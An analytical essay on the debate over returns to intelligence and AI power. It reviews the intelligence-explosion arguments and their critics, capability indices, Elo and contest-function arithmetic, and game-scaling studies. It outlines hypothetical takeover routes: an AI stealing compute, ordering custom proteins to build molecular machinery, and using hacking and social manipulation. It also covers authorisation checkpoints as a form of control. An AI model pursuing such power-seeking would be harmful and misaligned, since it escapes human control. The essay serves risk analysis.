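# Evidence That Could Settle the Dispute over Returns to Intelligence

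## What is the dispute about?

Returns to intelligence are the extra amount of some outcome that an agent gets when its cognitive capability rises and everything else stays fixed. People who fear that AI systems could take power and people who doubt it often disagree about how large these returns are above the level of the most capable humans. Suppose a developer builds an AI system that is as far above the best human strategist as that strategist is above an average adult, and gives it the budget, staff and information that a human chief executive or general would have. The system might win slightly more market share or territory than the human would have, or so much that its rivals could no longer do anything about it. Two people can disagree about which of these would happen even if they agree on every test score the system would get.

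The question of power depends on strategic returns, which are gains in things that other agents also want or can block, such as wins, resources, influence and control. On the diminishing view, intelligence beyond roughly the best human level brings an agent little more of these. On the compounding view, it keeps adding advantage, which the agent can reinvest to gain more.

### Three links

The story in which bigger data centres lead to an AI system controlling the world has three links, though it is often told as a single step. The computing link runs from computing power to capability, meaning what a system can do on cognitive tasks, as measured by tests. The outcomes link runs from capability to results in the world. The reinvestment link runs from those results back to capability, when a system uses the money, chips or ideas it has gained to improve itself or build a better successor.

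One of these can be high while another is low. A chess program turns computing power into excellent play, but that skill yields nothing outside chess. A trader who is right about one big deal may make a fortune and still have no way to turn the money into a better brain.

The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" concerns only the reinvestment link. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes this argument at the outset. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis in much the same terms: artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, the growth accelerates, and they quickly become orders of magnitude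 more intelligent than their makers. Neither statement is about power, so someone could expect an intelligence explosion but doubt that it would give machines much control over the world. Someone could also doubt that an explosion will happen and still fear a system that humans had built in the ordinary way.

### The diminishing view

AI researcher François Chollet set out one version of the sceptical case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes much of it in his point-by-point answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On outcomes, Chollet claims that a mind is one part of a larger system of body, tools, other people and culture, and that the environment holds people back more than the brain does. He reasons that if brains were the limit, people with extremely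 high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, and they don't. On reinvestment, he argues that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, and that bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep such loops to linear or S-shaped progress. Yudkowsky replies that world output has grown exponentially because smart agents work around bottlenecks.

In March 2026 posts, reproduced in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet added that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher, because past some point further improvement hardly matters. He concedes that individual humans are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from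 external tools.

Chollet's ratio leaves out speed and memory, which affect what a system can do on a task, so capability could keep rising long after the ratio had reached its limit. His remark about tools is also weaker than it looks. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only a handful at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures from the joint interaction of very many parts, a problem on which well-equipped human researchers had worked for decades. He attributes their difficulty to the narrowness of human working memory, which is conjecture. But storing things is different from combining them, and Chollet's posts do not address that difference.

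Other doubters think the world, rather than the mind, limits what intelligence can achieve. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, has to increase as well. They argue that many areas have a high "irreducible error", which remains however well one reasons because the phenomenon is partly random, and that humans already perform close to this limit. They give forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest as two examples, and make predictions about both.

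Irreducible error can make the returns to intelligence small. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, and that forecasts are scored by the squared distance between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A perfect reasoner says 70 per cent and has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A decent human forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected error of 0.22, which is only 0.01 higher.

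The weak spot is the phrase "everything anyone could find out", because the floor depends on which information and patterns an agent can reach, and a more capable agent may reach more of both. Smith raises this possibility with the idea of "cloud laws", which are regularities too diffuse for a human to grasp or communicate, but not for a machine. Language looked lawless to researchers until AI systems learned to produce it. Whether elections or wars resemble language in this respect is still an open empirical question.

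The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the advantage of greater intelligence shrinks over longer time horizons. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks as the forecast reaches further out. They expect the same for companies and countries, where many agents who are hard to predict interact over years. An AI engineer would therefore be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a smaller advantage, if any. They also argue that an AI system pursuing long-term goals should be compared with humans who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. Building such a system would not be enough for humans to lose control; systems with long-term goals would also have to be the only powerful ones in several key domains.

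As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, below doctors at about 1.2. They argue that if fast information-processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. That is a fair point, but chief executives' average scores also rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, and their pay nearly triples. This pattern is less favourable to their argument, as it fits the view that intelligence is one of several qualities useful for leadership.

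In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Richard Hanania, a self-described novice on AI, distinguishes two reasons why extra intelligence might not help. A problem can be too easy, like understanding that 5 × 5 = 25, so that a genius has no advantage. Or it can be too hard, like bringing democracy to China from outside, where he doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would achieve more than someone with an IQ of 120. He suspects that most problems are one or the other. But "too hard" here means too hard for any human so far, and the other side expects that to change.

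### The compounding view

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks how much further cognitive work an agent gets back when it invests cognitive work in improving its own cognition. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. When k is above 1, the reaction sustains itself and grows. He says explicitly that the comparison illustrates the question and is not an argument that minds behave like uranium.

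If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If good ideas get exponentially harder to find, an AI that invests work w gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, using natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately.

A k slightly above 1 corresponds to "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, AI systems gradually take over more of the world's cognitive labour and growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy takes between a month and a year to double, but no single system matters much compared with the whole.

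An "intelligence explosion" requires a k significantly above 1 and a short delay between investment and return. The delay matters as much as k. In the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay could be short for an AI system that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, because it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

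Yudkowsky expects something like an intelligence explosion mainly because an AI could use its advances to improve its own mind, which humans have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers produced gains that compounded, but nobody used those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. He also expects bottlenecks to limit an AI less than Chollet does, and this is probably their deepest disagreement. His reason is that an intelligent agent, unlike a nuclear chain reaction, looks for ways around whatever limits it.

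His illustrative scenario then moves from reinvestment to power. The AI solves protein structure prediction, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery. AlphaFold has since made much progress on the prediction step, and no takeover followed. This does not refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool with no plans of its own, but it shows that a capability on the imagined path to power can be developed without the rest of the scenario.

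The philosopher Nick Bostrom's contribution is more relevant to the outcomes link. As Barak and Edelman summarise it, he lists "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, improving AI systems, social manipulation and strategising. Barak and Edelman accept much of the list, but answer that hackers and researchers do not run countries, that humans with AI tools can defend themselves, and that an intelligence advantage can be worth little in persuasion, as when a person tries to talk a dog out of a bone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the other end of the range of views. Their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion in its title.

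### What limits intelligence when there is plenty of it?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed asking how large the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each kind of work, and which other factors limit progress when intelligence is abundant. People on either side of the dispute could try to answer these questions. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he treats intelligence as economists treat labour or land. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots helps very little. He expects AI to help build better AI, but by less than one might imagine, because these returns decrease.

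This is an intermediate position because the answer can differ from task to task, and because a shortage can be fixed, as when an air force buys more planes. Smith observes that AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics while employment and productivity look much as they did before. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom he quotes, blames governance and other frictions. Others he discusses suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Both explanations fit the employment and productivity data, but removing the frictions would have a large effect only if Teslo is right.

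### Diminishing is not the same as too little to matter

Returns diminish when each further unit of capability adds less than the one before, however large the total. Yudkowsky himself expects diminishing returns in this sense. In his reply to Chollet, he imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with computers to use but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might go 50 times faster rather than 1,000, which is a very poor return on the added speed but would still fit 50 years of AI research into one. He calls the inference from "limited" to "safe" the fallacy of "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still dangerous.

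Small advantages can also add up over repeated contests. Suppose superior intelligence raises an agent's chance of winning a round against a good human from 50 to 55 per cent. Over 1,000 independent rounds of equal weight, it wins the majority about 99.9 per cent of the time. Real struggles for power are rarely so orderly, because one early defeat can end them and opponents can learn or join forces against the stronger side. Still, an argument that intelligence gives only a slight edge per decision does not show that the edge stays slight over a decade.

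Compounding returns also don't imply that one agent will dominate before others can react. In the combustion case, returns compound in the full sense of the word, yet no single agent pulls away from the rest, and people have some chance to react. Power depends on how big an agent's advantage is over its best-equipped opponents and whether that advantage arrives faster than they can respond, and the shape of the returns curve alone doesn't determine either.

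The available evidence is spread unevenly over the three links. Curves that plot playing strength in chess or Go against computing power are mainly evidence about the computing link, and the only outcomes they measure are wins under fixed rules. Contests between AI agents of unequal ability test the outcomes link more directly, especially when many agents compete at once. The length of task that a system can complete measures capability, but is closer to paid work than an exam is. Falling research productivity, if it is general, weakens the reinvestment link, because each round of improvement then takes more research effort than the last. Studies of AI systems doing AI research provide direct evidence about that link. The careers of exceptional people are evidence about outcomes, but only within the range of human ability.

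## How can returns to intelligence be measured?

To plot returns to intelligence, researchers have to decide what counts as intelligence, what counts as the outcome, and what to hold fixed. Depending on these choices, the same data can give a curve that flattens or one that keeps climbing.

### Yardsticks for intelligence

Computing power (compute) is the easiest measure to use because it has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, and a true zero. But compute is an input to intelligence, and the capability that a given amount produces changes from year to year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year, though its estimates ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. A curve of capability against compute that includes models from different years therefore combines the effects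 of more compute and better methods.

A capability index is meant to measure intelligence itself. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), so it is 50 per cent when C equals D and close to 100 per cent when C is far higher than D.

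The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big its unit is. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this index but at least 35 per cent higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, so percentage changes in the index are meaningless.

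Differences in points mean more, since Epoch intends a step from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing depends on the S-shaped function that the statisticians chose. If they reported e^C instead of C and adjusted the function to match, the fit would be just as good, but a steady rise would become exponential growth. A steady rise in the index can also correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

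Agreement between indices does not remove the problem. *Messier* (2026) fitted a separate capability scale to models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index across 74 models. The two scales largely agree on which models are better, but this is no evidence about how much better they are, because stretching either scale does not change a rank correlation.

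Some people count model generations instead. Ho and colleagues suggest the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" as a unit many researchers can relate to, and put o1-mini half a jump above GPT-4. They admit that intuitions about such jumps are vague, and it is hard to say which tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best could do. Companies also decide what to call a new generation partly for marketing reasons.

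Researchers usually measure human intelligence with a test score such as IQ, which is scaled so that 15 points equal one standard deviation of the population. The step from 100 to 115 may not add the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) uses IQ as a proxy for skill, assumes that earnings rise exponentially with it, and uses the ratio of mean to median household income in the United States to set how steeply they rise. Each extra IQ point is worth more dollars than the last only because the paper assumes this exponential relationship.

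### What has to stay the same

The definition of returns to intelligence holds everything else fixed, which is hard to do in practice because more capable agents usually differ in other ways too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warns that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. If the better of two AI negotiators has also read more about the case, the comparison partly measures the effect of that extra information. A bigger budget or more time to think can distort the comparison in the same way, and the capability scores of Ho and colleagues leave out both speed and price.

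The number of copies is a special problem with AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Standard economic models of research add all researchers into a single total, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Running more copies increases the total work done but not the share of tasks AI can do.

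In Tadepalli's model, tasks that only humans can do limit how much AI can raise research output. If AI can do a fraction a of the tasks, even unlimited copies can raise output to at most (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers would produce alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent. These figures depend on the model, but they show why an experiment that gives the more capable agent extra copies cannot measure how much its better thinking contributed.

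### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an outcome for a one per cent change in an input. If an outcome grows as the input to the power 0.5, its elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input multiplies the outcome by about 1.41. With a constant elasticity between 0 and 1, each extra unit of input adds less than the one before, but the outcome still grows without limit. With a constant elasticity above 1, each extra unit adds more than the one before.

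The measured return to intelligence can depend on which other inputs are held fixed. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman models an AI project's progress as the product of software and hardware, each raised to a power called its elasticity. If both elasticities are 0.7, doubling the software alone multiplies progress by 1.62, a diminishing return, while doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2.64, an increasing return. A researcher should hold hardware fixed to isolate the value of better software, but let the AI spend its earnings on more hardware to test whether an advantage compounds.

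Elasticities compare percentage changes, so they need quantities with a meaningful zero, which index points lack. Tadepalli faces the same problem with the overall level of AI technology, which "has no natural units". The solution is to count how many times one measurable quantity doubles when another doubles, so that the arbitrary unit cancels out.

### Ratings, strength and win rates

Games have clear outcomes, and still the choice of scale can change the conclusion. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out how the two common scales are related. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and a player's expected score against an opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, is its share of their combined strength:

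expected score = own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

A lead of 400 rating points means ten times the strength and an expected score of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For any lead, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)).

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 70 points to a program's rating, and the program plays an opponent that starts out equally strong and never changes.

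| Compute | Rating lead | Strength relative to opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 70 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4× | 140 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 32× | 350 | 7.5 | 88% |
| 1,024× | 700 | 56 | 98.3% |
| 1,048,576× | 1,400 | 3,162 | 99.97% |

The rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Strength grows as compute to the power 70 / (400 × log₁₀ 2), which is 0.58, so each doubling of compute multiplies strength by about 1.5, and strength never levels off. This exponent is close to the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros measured for Connect Four and Pentago, where the trend held until the programs approached perfect play. The expected score, however, is almost flat after the first thousandfold increase in compute. Its elasticity with respect to compute is 0.58 times the share of points the program still loses, so the elasticity falls from 0.29 at the start to 0.01 at 1,024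 times the initial compute.

So a sceptic could use these results to show saturation, and someone worried about AI could use them to show growth without limit, and both would have their arithmetic right. But the win rate flattens because the program already wins almost every game, so the flattening is poor evidence that being stronger brings little advantage.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make the same point about AI metrics in general. They imagine a leading developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially and another with a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They call a metric "meek", as in "the meek shall inherit the earth", if the gap between the two developers' models on that metric eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" otherwise.

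They prove that any metric with an upper limit is meek, provided it rises smoothly with compute and never falls, because both developers end up close to the same limit. Metrics without a limit are mighty unless they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Win rates are therefore meek, but Bradley-Terry strength can be mighty if the game leaves enough room to improve. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer's extra power is worthless for that purpose.

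A bounded metric, such as accuracy per step, can often be converted into an unbounded one, such as the length of task an agent can complete. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If its error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps. Its accuracy per step has risen only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but the tasks it can complete with the same reliability are ten times as long.

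Which of these numbers matters depends on what people want from the agent. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, so she will eventually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. A second engineer wants to give the agent the longest task possible, and will keep gaining from better models.

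The theorem is about the very long run, which limits what it can show about power. Fogelson and colleagues note that, on a meek metric, the gap normally grows before it shrinks, and the cheaper model may take a long time to catch up. If the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime, it hardly matters that the gap would have closed later.

### From skill to prizes

A measure of strategic returns also needs a payoff rule that turns skill into a prize, because a rating lead isn't something that other agents want or can block. A contest function does this for a prize that can be shared, such as a market. In the simplest version, each agent's share equals its strength divided by the total strength of all competitors. Fogelson and colleagues mention that the Bradley-Terry formula can be pictured as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength and a random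 draw picks the winner. This picture also works for more than two players.

An agent with nine equally strong rivals gets 10 per cent of the market if it is as strong as each of them. It gets 18 per cent at twice their strength, 53 per cent at ten times and 92 per cent at a hundred times. While its share is small, doubling its strength nearly doubles the share, which levels off only when little of the market is left to take.

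Other prizes go entirely to whoever comes first, like a government contract awarded to the model with the best test score. If luck plays no part, the smallest lead wins the whole contract, and a larger lead adds nothing. The richer developer could win every such contract even on a meek metric, because its model stays slightly ahead while the gap shrinks. If luck matters, the expected prize depends on the chance of winning, so the returns are smoother.

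Because small advantages add up over repeated rounds, the size of a measured lead depends on what counts as one contest. In the example above, one doubling of compute gave an agent about a 60 per cent chance of winning. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of winning each round wins a best-of-101 match about 98 per cent of the time if the rounds are independent. A researcher would report a lead of about 70 points if she rated the agents on single rounds, but more than 650 if she rated them on whole matches.

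Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose the agent wins 60 per cent of rounds because it finds a strategy that works every time in 60 per cent of matches and finds nothing in the rest. Then it still wins only 60 per cent of matches, even if each match has 101 rounds. When a single loss is fatal, small differences in the win rate per round can matter a great deal. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 independent rounds, while one with a 99.9 per cent chance per round has a 90 per cent chance, although the two would look almost identical on a chart of win rates per round.

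### A model in which the advantage has a ceiling

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on how much faster a more intelligent agent can make discoveries. The agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would bring an improvement if tested. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, so its chance of success on each test is

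β + (1 − β) × r

Every test takes the same time for all agents, so the ratio of two agents' chances of success is also the ratio of their speeds. If half the hypotheses are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as a less intelligent one with β = 0.1, because random picks often work. If 5 per cent are useful, it is 6.2 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become extremely rare, the ratio approaches 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

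Luuk also simulated agents that had to test hypotheses in a certain order, because some discoveries depended on earlier ones. The agent with β = 0.9 finished 1.8 times as fast as the one with β = 0.1 in the easiest scenario, and 8.9 times as fast in a scenario with slow physical experiments and many useless hypotheses. In a digital scenario, mandatory waits for authorisation at ten important steps reduced the β = 0.9 agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that limiting what AI systems are allowed to do and know matters more than limiting their intelligence.

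The algebra is right, but Luuk chose the numbers that set the ceiling, and did not get β = 0.1 by measuring human scientists. Luuk also runs agents with β = 0.009 and 0.0009, for which the ceilings are 100 and 1,000, and the largest advantage in those simulations was about 82 times. Calculating the ceiling for a real AI system's advantage over a real scientist would require knowing β for both. Because β cannot exceed 1, the model also rules out an agent that does better than choosing perfectly from the given list, for instance by thinking of hypotheses that are not on it.

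The simulation's fixed testing time matters even more. A better scientist might design an experiment that settles ten questions at once, or build an instrument that makes later tests quicker. Luuk replies, correctly, that new methods need testing too, but concedes that better instruments could then speed up many later tests and that the simulation leaves this out. All the simulated agents also reach about the same final result, so intelligence can only save time. The simulation would therefore poorly describe a field where the best researchers find things that others never would.

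Even if all these assumptions held, a ninefold advantage could be decisive. In the physical scenario, the more intelligent agent finishes after 979 units of time and the other after 8,753. If the first to finish gets a patent or a weapon, the slower one gets nothing. Luuk says that the simulation does not represent competitive races and is not an empirical model of AI systems in use. Its results are calculated from assumptions rather than observed. It could become more informative if someone gave agents of different capability the same knowledge and laboratory, then recorded how many of their experiments succeeded and how long each one took.

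### What a measurement has to report

A study can provide evidence for either view only if it reports its raw results, such as who beat whom and how often, and not just a rating or an index. Readers can then convert the results to another scale and check whether the curve of returns still bends. The study should also report the compute, thinking time, number of copies, tools and information each agent had, and whether better methods or more training data accompanied the extra capability.

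The test must be hard enough that the most capable agents don't score near 100 per cent, because such scores cannot show whether a more capable agent would have done better. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks distinguish poorly between models when scores are near either end of the range. If the curve flattens, researchers have to determine whether the agents stopped improving or the test ran out of difficult questions. The tested range also has to extend beyond the best humans, because the two views disagree about that range.

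Finally, the study has to specify the prize and the payoff rule. If other agents want the prize and plenty of it is still to be won, but winnings stop growing while the agents' capability keeps rising, that is evidence for the diminishing view. Continued growth would be evidence of high strategic returns. Support for the compounding view also requires a record of what the winner could buy with the prize and how much that raised its capability in the next round.

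## Does playing strength in games level off as computing power grows?

In the board games that researchers have measured most carefully, a program's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time its computing power grows tenfold, and usually levels off only when the program plays almost perfectly. Chess engines gain less from each successive doubling of their thinking time, though much of that decline comes from draws. Games are well suited to studying how computing power affects playing strength because programs can play each other millions of times.

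### Games that a program can play perfectly

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and the board can be any size. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a neural network learns by playing against itself while a tree search looks ahead from each position. The networks varied in size and training time. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games, 1,024 for each pair. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave the rating scale a known top.

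The curves had the same shape on every board size. Below a certain amount of training compute, the models played no better than random. Above it, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the best models matched MoHex and could not improve further. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and Jones could predict the curves for large boards from those for small ones.

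Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. (A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute implies 70 per cent; two-thirds corresponds to 400.) The same odds result if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove more generally that keeping the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. So the Hex programs gained rating from extra compute only a little faster than repeated guessing would, if someone could always pick out the best guess. Language-model agents can be compared with the same 400-point rate. On long programming tasks they eventually fall below it, while the strongest human contestants keep improving.

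A program can also use compute during the game, by searching further before each move. Jones found that a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the playing compute. This tradeoff held until the program was hardly searching at all. But when a single trained network was given more playing compute, its rating rose along an S-shaped curve and then flattened. This matters for chess because most experiments there change only the program's thinking time.

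Neumann and Gros did the same kind of study with Connect Four and with Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. A Pentago player has up to 288 options per turn and a Connect Four player at most seven, yet the two curves were almost identical. Their compute exponent of 0.55 corresponds to 220 rating points per tenfold increase in compute. That is less than half the slope in Hex, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. Strength rose faster with network size, by about 350 points per tenfold increase, as long as each network trained long enough. Both curves flattened at the top, where the largest Connect Four networks were within 10 points of a program that solves the game exactly.

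### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained similar agents on two other games, checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture each other's seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play does not explain this peak, because Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

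Neumann and Gros's explanation starts from Zipf's law, which says that an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Board positions in AlphaZero's practice games follow a similar pattern, and the networks learn common positions best. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and games end in many different ways, so any particular late position is rare. In checkers and Oware, the board empties and many games reach the same few endings. As training went on, the largest Oware networks became very good at these endings but worse at openings. The gain didn't make up for the loss, because a tree search can play most endings well without a good network. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the networks forgot the openings because the estimated value of an opening keeps shifting during training,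 while that of an ending is settled. The evidence for checkers is weaker than for Oware.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to single-player video games. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels, and on each level the agent with the higher score in each pair counted as the winner. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game. Zheng and colleagues fitted these slopes to small training runs and tested them on larger ones. The predictions were off by less than 45 points at ten times the compute, but at a hundred times, the agents' ratings were about 80 points below the predictions in both games.

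The shortfall in Craftax is larger than it looks. The last tenfold increase in compute added about 123 points, rather than 224, when we compare only the agents whose size Zheng and colleagues chose by formula. The agent scored only 54 per cent on the benchmark, so it still had more to learn. But they tried only one network size at the largest scale, so it is unclear whether the gains were levelling off or the settings were poor. At a much smaller scale, they also saw a larger network fall behind a smaller one and then overtake it again, apparently because agents that learned to enter the dungeon stopped fighting enemies. They doubt that one scaling law fits every game.

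### Thinking time in chess

In a time-odds match, an engine plays a copy of itself that has more time per move. The computer-chess site rebel13.nl ran many such matches in October 2021, repeatedly doubling the average time per move from one second to sixteen. The table gives the rating gain at each doubling, with the share of drawn games in brackets.

| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s |
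|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | +38 (84%) | +35 (83%) | +15 (88%) | +24 (89%) |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 (3,650) | +52 (76%) | +43 (80%) | +35 (81%) | +24 (92%) |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | +88 (65%) | +81 (70%) | +74 (68%) | +54 (76%) |
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | +121 (39%) | +114 (38%) | +124 (36%) | +112 (44%) |

In rebel13.nl's rating list, which pools all the Stockfish 14 matches, the four doublings added 37, 35, 15 and 27 points. The dip at the third doubling is probably noise, since the sixteen-second version played only 1,000 games and most were draws. But the general decline is real, and the strongest engines gain the least. Fruit, which is about 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14, gained almost as much from the last doubling as from the first.

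Experiments with older engines cover a wider range of computing power. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained 303 points when it searched 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, but only 79 when it searched 4 million instead of 2 million. A newer engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points. A smaller, weaker network trained to imitate the full one gained 176 points from the same increase.

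### Why did the curve flatten?

If a program's rating stops rising as it gets more compute, the game may be nearly solved, the rating method may be understating real differences in strength, or the program may have stopped improving. These explanations have very different implications for the dispute over returns to intelligence, and they cannot be told apart from a rating curve alone.

The obvious way to check whether a game is nearly solved is to have the program play a perfect opponent. MoHex did this for Hex and the solver did it for Connect Four, which settled the matter in both cases. Nobody has a perfect opponent for chess or Go. The best substitute is a copy of the program with far more time, which can show that the program is not perfect but can't show that it is. Stockfish 14 with one second per move scored only 33 per cent against itself with sixteen seconds, so the one-second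 version clearly had room to improve. According to rebel13.nl, some people in the 1990s expected every game between top engines to be a draw once they searched 14 half-moves deep. Stockfish 14 searches about twice as deep and still loses games to a copy with more time.

Researchers have to check the raw results to see whether the rating is compressing differences. With two seconds per move, Stockfish 14 won about 13 per cent of its games against the one-second version and lost under 3 per cent, or about five wins for every loss. Fruit, with the same time advantage, won 48 per cent and lost 13 per cent, or fewer than four wins for every loss. Yet Fruit gained 121 points and Stockfish only 38, because so many of Stockfish's games were draws. If two copies of Stockfish kept playing until one of them won a game, the copy with twice the time would win about 84 per cent of these contests, equivalent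 to a lead of nearly 290 points. Doubling Stockfish's thinking time is therefore worth 38 points if a draw counts as half a win, but nearly 290 if draws are ignored.

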